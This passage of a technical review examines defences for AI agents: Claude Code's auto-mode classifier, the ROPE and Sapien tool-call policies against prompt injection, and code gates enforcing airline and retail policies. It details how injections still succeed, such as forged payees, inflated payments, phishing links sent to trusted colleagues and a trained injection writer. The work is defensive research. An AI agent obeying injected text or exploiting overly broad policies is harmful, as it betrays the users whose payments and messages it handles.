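Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the default on every plan for interactive terminal sessions and sessions in VS Code, a code editor. Exceptions include organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, again for the Pro, Max and Team plans.

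The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so the error rates for the two stages describe an older version. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code runs, ordinary software now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier still decides whether to allow the command, but it no longer has to infer whether unsaved changes exist.

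In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews the actions. If the server returns no verdict, Anthropic's software denies the action, the opposite of CAITLYN's default. Denying is the safer choice for a command that can't be undone, although a server fault can then stop legitimate work.

Some deletions no longer depend on the classifier. When code detects an attempt to delete the user's home folder or another critical location, the software prompts the user in a terminal session and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The check doesn't detect every such command, so Anthropic advises users not to treat it as a substitute for operating system restrictions.

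Edits in the project folder still skip the classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, confirms this for version 2.1.288. Claude Code now makes an exception for a list of protected files and folders, including those that hold its own settings or run commands automatically. The edits in AmPermBench would probably still skip the classifier, because they changed ordinary project files that happened to control something important.

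## ROPE and Sapien: rules on the parameters of each tool call

Auto mode's classifier never receives tool results, so it can't determine where Claude got a value. Many tool calls are harmful because of where a value came from. For example, a payment to an account number the user typed is normal, but the same payment may be theft if the number came from a stranger's email, even if the email looks harmless.

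Two recent systems handle such cases with rules on parameters. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) restricts where the value of each sensitive parameter may come from. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that holds an agent to a policy written for its task. Both systems check whether a value may fill a given parameter in the current task, and neither tries to establish whether a text is hostile.

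### A payee found only in a bill

In one of the tasks used to test ROPE, a user asks an agent to get the electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The agent visits the site, downloads the bill and proposes paying 1,810 to the account number printed on it.

If an attacker had replaced only the account number, the bill would contain no instruction to the model, and a detector would have very little to recognise. ROPE instead checks whether the account number appears in the texts it trusts for this parameter. The number appears in none of them, so ROPE refuses the payment, as it would refuse an attacker's number. In this test nobody had attacked the agent, and the refusal left a genuine bill unpaid.

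### One table, one model call and a fixed check

ROPE needs one step of preparation for each set of tools, followed by three steps for each task:

1. **Setup.** Developers list every tool that changes something or sends data out, with the parameters through which an attacker could do harm. Each of these parameters gets a default rule. For the experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the table from the tool descriptions, and the researchers reviewed it and then kept it fixed.
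2. **Routing.** A language model called the router reads the user's request, the table and trusted facts about the account, such as the user's contacts. It names the sources that the user referred to and can replace a default rule that doesn't suit the task. It never reads emails, web pages or other tool results.
3. **Compilation.** Code combines the default rules with the router's changes into a policy that stays the same until the task ends.
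4. **Verification.** When the agent proposes a call to a listed tool, code checks every sensitive parameter and blocks the call if any value breaks its rule. Calls to all other tools go through.

The condition for a call to tool *f* with arguments *x* is:

*x_p* ∈ *Adm_t*(*π*(*f*, *p*)) for every sensitive parameter *p*

Here *π*(*f*, *p*) is the task's rule for that parameter, and *Adm_t* is the set of values the rule admits at step *t*. This set can grow as the agent reads more trusted text, so the agent can find an address halfway through a task and use it. The policy doesn't prescribe an order of steps.

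### Trust anchors and the SOURCED rule

The rules refer to three kinds of trusted text, which Ma and colleagues call trust anchors:

- **T1:** the user's request, and identity details that the platform maintains, such as the user's own email address
- **T2:** content that has an unforgeable origin and comes from a source the user named, such as an email from a colleague's verified address
- **T3:** the user's own authoritative records, such as the platform's log of completed orders

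Everything else is untrusted, including web pages and the contents of files. Ordinary code sorts the texts by the tool that returned them and the platform's record of who sent them, and ignores their content. An email that appears to come from a colleague but has a different verified sender therefore stays untrusted.

The default rule for the recipients of payments and emails is called SOURCED. It accepts a value from T1 or T2. In full, it accepts a value *v* at step *t* if and only if:

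- there is a text *c* that belongs to the request, to the user's identity details, or to an earlier tool result whose verified sender is among the sources that the router named; and
- *c* consists of *u*, *v* and *w* in that order, where *u* doesn't end and *w* doesn't begin with a letter, a digit or one of the characters . _ @ + - :

The second condition rules out partial matches. If a trusted email mentions account 70412, the rule doesn't accept 0412. When a parameter holds a list of recipients, each recipient must pass, so an injection can't add an address to the list.

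A second rule, RECORD, accepts values from T1 or T3. The router can choose it when the request refers to something the user has done before, such as paying a known account. The two rules give these verdicts on the electricity payment:

| Where the payee's account number appears | SOURCED | RECORD |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | Accept | Accept |
| In an email from the company's verified address, which the user named | Accept | Refuse |
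| In an email that only claims to come from the company | Refuse | Refuse |
| In the bill from the website | Refuse | Refuse |
| In the user's log of past payments | Refuse | Accept |

Other parameters have different rules. A new password must appear in the request itself. The agent can delete a repository only if the router has fixed the target to one the user named. The FREE rule accepts any value and is used for parameters such as the text of an email the user asked the agent to write.

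### What the proof covers

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text that an attacker can write never reaches a parameter with a source rule. They also prove that rewording such text can't change the verdict on a given value. Paraphrasing weakened the phrase filter that Maiorano tested, but ROPE's verifier doesn't use the wording. Rewording can still change which calls the agent proposes.

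The proofs require the platform to record senders truthfully, the table to include every parameter that can do harm, and the user's records to stay trustworthy while the agent works. The agent itself could break the last condition by copying a bank account number from a web page into the user's shopping profile, where a later payment might use it as a trusted record. ROPE's table therefore accepts a new bank account number for the profile only from the user's request. More generally, the rule for writing to a record must be at least as strict as any rule that later relies on that record.

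Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers only where a value came from. An injection can still steer the agent from one accepted payee to another. If a colleague forwards an attacker's message, an account number in it would count as coming from the colleague. The table also marks a payment's recipient as sensitive but not its amount, so an injection could inflate a payment to a legitimate payee. The refund shop's limit caps the amount but accepts any payee, so a developer could sensibly use both rules.

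### CaMeL and Progent

Both systems build on work from 2025. In CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a program, and the system tracks where each value in the program came from. In Progent, a model writes rules that allow or deny tool calls and can revise them after the agent has received tool results. Tiffany and colleagues object that CaMeL's fixed program suits only single-turn tasks. Ma and colleagues object that a model that reads tool results while enforcing a policy is exposed to injection. Both teams were presenting rival systems, so their assessments are not neutral.

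### ROPE on open-ended tasks

The main test used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks involving code repositories, shopping and everyday errands, in which agents often have to discover part of the plan as they go. Its 560 attack cases each pair a user's task with an attacker's goal. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. DRIFT, the strongest rival, derives an expected course of action from the request and uses a language model to judge departures from it.

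| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under fixed attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 35.7% | 49.6% | 37.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 45.0% | 19.4% | 33.7% | – |
| PIGuard | 16.7% | 3.3% | 1.3% | – |
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% | – |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Progent | 6.7% | 11.5% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 19.3% | 3.2% | 7.4% |
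| ROPE | 36.7% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Of the three detectors, Prompt Guard 2 barely interfered with the agent's work but let a third of the attacks succeed. PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent then completed few of its tasks. With ROPE, two of the 560 fixed attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 22 of the 60 tasks, compared with 28 without a defence.

With ROPE, the number of completed tasks fell by a different amount for each model. It went from 32 to 27 with GPT-4o, from 39 to 27 with Qwen3-235B, and from 22 to 13 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. ROPE's headline claim that it keeps up to 84% of an undefended agent's completed tasks is based on the GPT-4o result, and the equivalent figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 59%.

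One task shows why ROPE completed more tasks than DRIFT. The user asks the agent to download a document that Lily linked to in an email, summarise it and send her the summary. DRIFT guessed Lily's address from the request, then rejected the correct address from her email because it didn't match the guess. ROPE's router named Lily as a source, so the verifier accepted both the link and the address.

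The adaptive attacks came from AutoDojo, in which a language model revises each attack over six rounds against the running defence. Against the undefended agent, they succeeded less often than the fixed attack, so ROPE's 0.2% is weak evidence of how it would perform against stronger attackers. The proof about rewording is a better reason for confidence. With Qwen3-235B, adaptation raised the success rate of attacks on DRIFT, which relies on a model's judgment, from 7.1% to 28.5%, while the rate for ROPE stayed at 0.2%.

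Only the AgentDojo tests included adaptive attacks on the detectors. With GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 0% to 26.7% against PIGuard and from 7.6% to 16.0% against ProtectAI v2. The rate against ROPE fell from 3.7% to 2.8%. In a separate test on AgentDojo tasks, attacks that spread their goal over several steps succeeded in 71.0% of cases against undefended GPT-4o-mini and in none against ROPE.

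ROPE's advantage over similar systems is much smaller on AgentDojo, where Progent and DRIFT also allowed few successful attacks and completed tasks well. AgentDojo's requests specify more of the task, so a plan based on the request alone is more often right. Some of ROPE's developers also helped create AgentDyn and AutoDojo, so an independent test on other tasks would be useful.

The researchers also corrected how the benchmarks scored three attack goals. The scoring for one goal had counted a workspace invitation as a successful attack even when the defence blocked it. They applied the corrections to every defence, but systems that block calls probably benefit most. The change seems fair, since a blocked invitation does no harm.

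### The attacks and tasks that ROPE got wrong

Across both benchmarks and all the models, 51 fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE:

- In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which promoted a particular hotel. No tool call was involved.
- In 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content to a recipient that the user had chosen. Most were phishing links in messages to a named colleague.
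- In seven cases, the user had left a sensitive value to text that an attacker could write, and the rule allowed it.

Blocking the second group would require judging the message itself. The user chose the recipient, and the body can be any text, so a source rule has nothing to check it against. A detector on outgoing messages might catch some of these links, so it could be useful even with a strict rule on recipients.

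Without any attack, the agents failed 215 of 411 tasks under ROPE, but only 96 of those failures involved a refusal by ROPE. In 83 of the 96, the legitimate value appeared only in untrusted text, like the account number in the electricity bill. Ten involved a difference in wording, such as an event title that the agent phrased differently from the request. In the other three, the rule was stricter than the task required.

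The 83 refusals are hard to avoid without letting attacks through, because the genuine account number and a forged one would come from the same place. The user could solve this by typing the number. The electricity company could also send its bills from a verified address that the user names in the request, or sign them in a way the platform can check.

### When the router makes a mistake

The router is the only language model ROPE uses at run time apart from the agent. Like the detector in the refund example, it runs before a deterministic check and can be wrong. But it doesn't decide whether the check runs, because the verifier examines every call to a sensitive tool. A wrong decision by the router only changes which rule the verifier applies.

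To see what the router contributes, Ma and colleagues replaced it with fixed policies and with cheaper models. The results are for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn under the fixed attack:

| How ROPE chose the rules | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Every value must appear in the request | 18.3% | 0% |
| Default table, no router | 25.0% | 0% |
| Any value found in the environment is acceptable | 35.0% | 30.6% |
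| Claude Opus 4.8 as router | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as router | 23.3% | 5.8% |
| Opus, never looser than the defaults | 36.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, never looser than the defaults | 18.3% | 0% |

A good router increased the number of completed tasks by seven out of 60 compared with the default table. Using Gemini 3 Flash as the router gave worse results on both measures than using no router. Gemini loosened 67 rules over the 60 tasks, while Opus loosened two.

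The last two rows show the effect of a simple safeguard, in which code discards every change that would make a rule looser than its default. The router's mistakes can then reduce the number of completed tasks but can't weaken the defaults. Opus did no worse with this restriction, probably because most of its benefit came from correctly naming the sources that users had in mind.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

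ROPE records which trusted texts the agent has read, but its rules don't restrict the order of calls. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a tight policy must also take account of what the agent has already done. In their example, a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent the user money last week. An allowlist, which only lists the tools the agent may use, would have to permit both the tool that lists transactions and the tool that sends money, so the agent could send any amount to anyone.

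A Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. In Sapien's notation, it might look like this:

`list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(p), amount=PREDICATE(q))`

The full stop means "then", and `@past` stores the result of the first call. The predicates *p* and *q* are short Python functions that compare the proposed recipient and amount with the stored transactions. A payment fails if the agent proposes it before listing the transactions.

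The policy's predicates must match the recipient and the amount to the same transaction. Suppose an attacker sent the user 1 last week and someone else sent 500. If the policy checks the two values separately, the attacker passes as a sender and 500 passes as an amount, so the attacker could receive the 500.

Before the agent starts work, a language model drafts a policy from the user's request and the tool documentation, checks the draft against a list of common faults and produces the final version. During the task, the enforcer checks each call against the policy and the record of earlier calls. If it denies a call, it tells the agent which argument failed and includes the predicate's code, so that the agent can try again. This also shows a hijacked agent the exact rule, which helps an attacker only if the rule allows something harmful.

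The enforcer sometimes has to track more than one interpretation of the agent's calls. Suppose a task is to forward an invoice and reply to Bob, and each part begins with a search of the inbox. After two searches, it may be unclear which search belongs to which part, so the enforcer keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored results. When the agent forwards a message, the enforcer discards any possibility in which that message doesn't count as the invoice. To do this, it compiles the policy into a nondeterministic finite automaton, in which one call can lead to several next states.

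### Where Sapien's models read untrusted text

Like ROPE's router, the model that writes Sapien's initial policy reads nothing that an outside attacker can write, so an injected email can't make it add a recipient. Most detectors, by contrast, have to read the attacker's text.

Sapien makes two exceptions at run time. One is for requests such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", where nobody can write a useful policy before seeing the list. The initial policy allows the agent to fetch the list and leaves the rest blank for a model to fill in after reading the list. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user has delegated the instructions to the page. That is reasonable if only the user can edit the list, but an attacker who can edit the list can also influence the policy.

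The other exception is for properties that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A policy can have a language model check these, showing it only the texts it needs. An injection may fool this model, but the model's approval can't override any other part of the policy. If the policy permits one email to Alice, a fooled model may approve a bad summary, but the email can still go only to Alice.

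Sapien could also handle the electricity bill differently from ROPE, because its language allows a rule that the payee must appear in the bill the agent downloaded. With that rule, the agent would pay the genuine bill but also a forged one. Sapien doesn't require anyone to label data sources as trusted or untrusted, so the model that writes the policy has to decide whether a source like the bill is acceptable.

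### Sapien against a fully hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues tested the policy without running live injections. They assumed an attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every check by a language model would approve the attack, and that any part of the policy written from attacker-controlled text would permit everything. A program tried known attacks where available, another model searched for new ones, and the researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

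This test is stricter than measuring an ordinary attack success rate because it doesn't count the agent's own resistance, so we can't compare its results directly with ROPE's 0.3%. The evaluation included no detectors either. It compared Sapien with a tool allowlist that a model wrote for each task.

| Benchmark | Models | Attack cases | Ruled out by allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
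| AgentDojo | Four | 949 per model | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks | Four | 40 per model | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

The models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The allowlist did well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Toolathlon has longer tasks and no attacks, so the researchers wrote attack goals that involve misusing tools the task requires. Sapien ruled out about twice as many of these as the allowlist did, but more than a third remained possible with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

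Sapien has both rules on arguments and memory of earlier steps, and the allowlist has neither, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the memory. Testing a version with rules on arguments but no access to earlier results would have shown this.

Sapien had little effect on ordinary work. Agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did with no policy. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. In each run, the agent and the policy writer used the same model, so these results include the mistakes of several different policy writers.

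The larger drawback is the added time. A check in code takes less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, depending on the model. Tasks on AgentDojo took an average of 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds with no policy. On Toolathlon, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds, a much smaller proportional increase because the tasks are longer.

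### Policies that are too narrow or too wide

A model that writes a policy without seeing the data has to guess what the data looks like. In one AgentDojo task, the policy used the hotel name from the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another task, the policy left out a tool that the agent needed for a lookup.

Returning a denial to the agent helps when there is another way to do the task. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 denials, because most denials blocked the action the user had asked for, which had no alternative.

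Some policies were too broad. Several restricted an agent to the right code repository but not to the right file, so a hijacked agent could have changed other files there. Another policy used the wrong name for a parameter, which left the real one unrestricted. Imprecise policies of this kind accounted for 16% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out on Toolathlon, and a better policy writer could have prevented those attacks.

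Better rules of the same kind wouldn't prevent most of the remaining attacks. In 84% of them on Toolathlon and 82% on AgentDojo, telling harmless from harmful behaviour depended on the meaning of a text. One attacker, for instance, wanted the agent to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation in a summary of interview feedback. In that attack, the agent writes the right file in the right place but with the wrong content.

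Tool calls that only read data can also be harmful. Sapien's policies often let agents open any web page so that they could explore. In one AgentDojo attack, the attacker only tries to get the agent to visit a page of the attacker's choosing. Unrestricted browsing accounted for 16% of the AgentDojo attacks that Sapien failed to rule out. ROPE's table treats a web page's address as a sensitive parameter. This blocks such visits, but the agent can then follow only links from sources that its rules accept.

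### The conflict that PISmith found

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write injections using only the responses of the system under attack. They tested it against eight defences, including the detectors PIGuard and Prompt Guard, several methods that clean up or reinforce the prompt, and a model trained to resist injection. They found that none both withstood the attacks and preserved normal performance. ROPE's comparison of detectors shows the same trade-off, with Prompt Guard 2 at one extreme and ProtectAI v2 at the other.

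None of the eight defences applied a policy to tool calls, so the results don't show whether ROPE or Sapien would face the same conflict. There is good reason to expect them to resist this kind of attacker better. On AgentDyn, PISmith's injections succeeded in 60% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano, compared with 1% for a plain injection. If such an injection got an agent to propose a payment to the attacker's account, ROPE would still look for the account number in the same trusted texts and refuse the payment. But nobody has reported running PISmith against either system, and a trained attacker might learn to find policies that are too wide.

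ROPE also reduced completion of normal tasks on AgentDyn by 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, and much of that loss came from values that appeared only in untrusted text. A developer can relax the rule for such values and accept some attacks, or keep it and leave some legitimate tasks, such as paying bills, unfinished. The developer can at least make this choice explicitly for each parameter, whereas lowering a detector's threshold affects every kind of text at once.

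ROPE and Sapien also don't apply to most of PISmith's tests. In 13 of its benchmarks, the model answers questions or summarises documents, and an attack succeeds if the answer does what the attacker wanted, for example by including a phishing link. These tasks involve no tool calls to check. A developer who wants to protect such answers still needs a detector, a more resistant model or a reader who checks the source.

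## Policy gates for customer-service agents

ROPE and Sapien are meant to stop attackers, but an agent can also break the rules while helping an honest customer. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The airline's policy, which is in the model's instructions, forbids this. If the model overlooks the rule and calls the cancellation tool, the tool may check only that the reservation exists and then cancel it without an error. The agent then tells the passenger that the ticket is cancelled.

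This conversation contains no prompt injection for a detector to find. But the rule depends mostly on facts in the airline's database, so code can check it before the call runs.

### Four hand-written gates

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such checks on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the agent. A task counts as completed only if the database ends in the right state. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the final state was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

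The researchers put four gates in front of the tools that change bookings:

- **Cancellation:** the reservation must qualify under the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already flown.
- **Baggage:** an update must not remove bags or charge wrongly for free ones.
- **Passengers:** the number of passengers must stay the same.
- **Reading first:** the agent must have read a record in the current session before it changes that record.

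Each gate is a small function that looks at the proposed call and the current database, calls no model and changes nothing. Based on the airline's policy, the cancellation gate could look like this:

```
cancellation_gate(tool, args, database):
    if tool is not cancel_reservation: allow
    r = database.reservation(args.reservation_id)
    if any flight in r has been flown: reject
    if r was booked in the last 24 hours: allow
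    if the airline cancelled the flight: allow
    if r is in business class: allow
    if r has travel insurance: allow
    reject
```

The insurance line is looser than the policy, which accepts insurance only if it covers the passenger's reason for cancelling. The passenger gives that reason in conversation, so the gate can't look it up.

When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If the gate crashes, the software records the error and lets the call run unchecked.

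| Agent's model | Runs per condition | Completed without gates | Completed with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The agent also became more consistent. The share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini completed in all five of its runs rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

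The repeated test used new random seeds but the same 50 tasks, so it rules out lucky sampling but doesn't show that the gates work on new tasks. Reddy and colleagues also chose the four gates using results from the smaller model. The gain was 30.0 points on eight tasks picked because they often led to this kind of failure, so the benefit depends heavily on how often customers ask for something the policy forbids.

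### Why blocking a call can complete a task

When a policy gate blocks a forbidden cancellation, the database stays unchanged, and the agent can look for a permitted action or tell the customer that the airline can't do what they asked. Without the gate, the cancellation would leave the database in the wrong state, and the agent would have no reason to repair it because it received no error.

The results fit this explanation. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired at least once, gpt-4o-mini's completion rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could easily be chance.

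In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them. The false information can mislead the model, but it doesn't change the database. In another task, the gates repeatedly blocked the violation, but the agent never found a permitted alternative and failed all five runs.

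Gates add little when the tools already enforce the policy. In the benchmark's retail tasks, a forbidden cancellation returns an error that the agent can respond to. The completion rate there was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, over 64 runs. The difference could be due to chance, although a bug in the gates did block some corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. A company that controls its own tools can put the rules in the tools and avoid maintaining them twice.

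Reddy and colleagues did not determine how much of the gain comes from the block itself. The rejection message also identifies the rule the agent was about to break, and they did not test whether stating those rules more forcefully in the prompt would have a similar effect.

### Deterministic gates with wrong rules

The refund example assumed that the limit check raises no false alarms. That is reasonable for a comparison with 100, but a more complicated rule can encode the policy incorrectly. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution for the task, and counted a block as correct if the reference solution didn't make that change either. The comparison included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that they left out of the final set.

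| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Reading first | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Like the other gates, it is deterministic, so it will repeat these mistakes until someone corrects the rule.

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost the entire gain to the cancellation gate. Removing it from the set of five lowered the completion rate by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised the rate by 3 to 6 points. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the main results, so they don't reliably show how much each gate contributed.

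The gates can also fit one model better than another. With gpt-5.2, three tasks on which gates fired had lower completion rates than before.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Writing gates by hand takes time, and someone has to revise them whenever the policy changes. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that produces the rules from the policy document:

1. Code splits the document into clauses.
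2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It has to choose each rule's condition from a fixed list that a person prepared, with entries such as "the cabin is basic economy". The model does this five times.
3. Code checks each candidate against the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects it if necessary. It then drops candidates that most of the five attempts didn't produce.
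4. Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks the call until its condition holds. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a prohibition lets it through, so the compiler generally uses preconditions for matters such as customer confirmation.

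While the agent works, the gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the model's claim that the customer has agreed to a change doesn't count. A customer's "yes" covers only one attempt. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent's second attempt because the customer hadn't confirmed again. Instead of asking, the agent transferred the customer to a human.

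### What the static checks establish

Many of the model's candidate rules could not have worked. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that the agent needed to identify the customer, so no conversation could have got past this step.

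The compiler's checks find such faults without a model or a theorem prover. They remove a tool from a rule if the agent needs that tool to satisfy the rule's condition. They also verify that the tool has the argument the rule reads, that some available tool can satisfy the condition, and that rules requiring confirmation apply only to tools that change something.

For the airline, 29 of 79 candidate rules had a structural fault, and ten rules remained after the compiler repaired or rejected candidates and merged duplicates. For retail, seven of 53 candidates had a structural fault, and five rules remained. In a separate test with every check switched off, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not work.

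The checks guarantee that no individual rule has any of the listed faults. Two rules can still block each other if each guards the tool that the other needs. The checks also don't show that a rule means the same as its clause, or that every clause produced a rule. The model proposed rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

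Yu and colleagues therefore added a second test, which replays the rules over recordings of an agent working without a gate. It flags any rule that would have blocked at least 90% of the calls to a tool in runs where the agent completed its task. For instance, a telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but it blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests in the replay.

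### Fewer violations, and sometimes fewer actions

The main tests used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.3 70B, as the agent.

| Tasks and model | Changes made without gate | Share that broke policy | Changes made with gate | Share that broke policy | Tasks completed without gate | Tasks completed with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma | 353 | 66.3% | 116 | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
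| Airline, Llama | 413 | 86.9% | 28 | 7.1% | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| Retail, Gemma | 611 | 30.8% | 582 | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Of the three differences in completed tasks, only Llama's is statistically clear. Gemma's improvement on the airline tasks is clearer when success means completing a task two, three or four times in a row.

With the gate, Llama completed the task in 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 changes across all 250, so at least 89 runs succeeded without changing any booking. The right outcome for many airline tasks is evidently to change nothing, so a gate that refused every change would also score well on them. Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report that baseline. The retail result is better evidence that a gate can prevent violations without stopping ordinary work, because the number of changes hardly fell there.

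The violation rates also depend on how one reads the policy, which is ambiguous about whether the customer must confirm every change separately. A rule in code has to use one reading, and these rates assume separate confirmation. If one "yes" covers several changes that the agent announced together, Gemma's rate without the gate is 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail.

Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules to avoid judging the gate by its own. Both sets contained the same mistake about basic economy tickets. Under the policy, customers can't change the flights on these tickets, but they can upgrade the cabin. The gate refused these upgrades, and the hand-written rules counted them as violations. This affected only ten of the 234 airline violations recorded for Gemma. The researchers found the error by having another model review refused calls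 and then checking its objections against the policy and the booking records.

### Comparison with a model-based verifier

PolicyGuard, a system by Kang, Yu and Hwang, also compiles a written policy in advance, but into checklists for a language model. Before each proposed change, the model reads the whole conversation and decides whether to allow the change. Yu and colleagues built their own version of this design and compared it with their gate on 250 airline simulations with Gemma as the agent.

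| | Compiled gate | PolicyGuard-style verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per simulation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Model calls for checking | 0 | 347 |
| Tasks completed | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 32.0% | 38.0% |

The verifier made simulations 74% longer, while the gate took about three microseconds per decision. Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically clear. When a locally run model replaced the original verifier model, the share of tasks completed in all five runs fell to 16.0%, clearly below the gate's result.

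The comparison doesn't show which system enforces the policy better, because it includes no violation rate for the verifier. It also used a version of PolicyGuard rebuilt by the other system's developers, and the original might perform differently. A model that reads the conversation has at least one potential advantage, since it can consider whether a passenger's insurance covers their reason for cancelling. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules for counting violations omit this requirement.

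### Rules on the order of calls

Policies can also restrict the order of calls, as Sapien's do. Simple order rules, such as the gate that requires reading first, need no special machinery. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which provides a general language for such rules and translates them into first-order logic.

In one of their examples, a shop's agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. A slightly shortened version of the rule is:

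`Before(get_order_details(order_id=o), True, f:find_user_id_by_email(email=.*), output(f) == state(order_belongs_to(o)))`

This corresponds to the logical condition:

∀*t* [call(*t*) = get_order_details(*o*) → ∃*t′* < *t* (call(*t′*) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(*t′*) = owner(*o*))]

The agent may request an order's details only after it has looked up a customer by email and that lookup has returned the order's owner. The `True` means that the rule applies to every order.

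Agent-C keeps a record of all tool calls and their results. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and passes the record and the rules to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver checks whether at least one continuation of the record satisfies every rule.

This matters for rules about future actions, such as a rule that an agent must close any file it opens. Opening a file doesn't break this rule, because the agent can still close it later. A check on each call in isolation can't express this rule. The solver also checks all the rules together, so it can reject a call that would make it impossible to satisfy them all.

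Agent-C applies the rules while the model is generating the call. With an open-weight model, it can control individual tokens, so it checks the type of each argument as it appears and runs the solver once the call is complete. If the call fails, Agent-C discards the tokens back to the name of the tool and has the model generate another call. Commercial models don't give outside software enough control for this, so when a call fails, Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again. On retail tasks, an agent using the open-weight model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% with token-level control and 36.5% with repeated prompting.

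Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the rules before a call that Agent-C allows, it still satisfies them afterward. As in the solver's test, a record satisfies the rules if a compliant continuation still exists. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the database in the meantime, and it can't show that the rules express the shop's policy correctly.

Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's policy compliance from 93.0% to 100% on retail tasks and from 70.0% to 100% on airline tasks. If compliance here means obeying the enforced rules, the proof already implies 100%. The task completion rate is more informative, and it rose slightly, from 76.5% to 80.5% for retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% for airline. Agent-C also increased the average time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, from 333 seconds without any safeguard to 480 seconds.

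### What different systems can express

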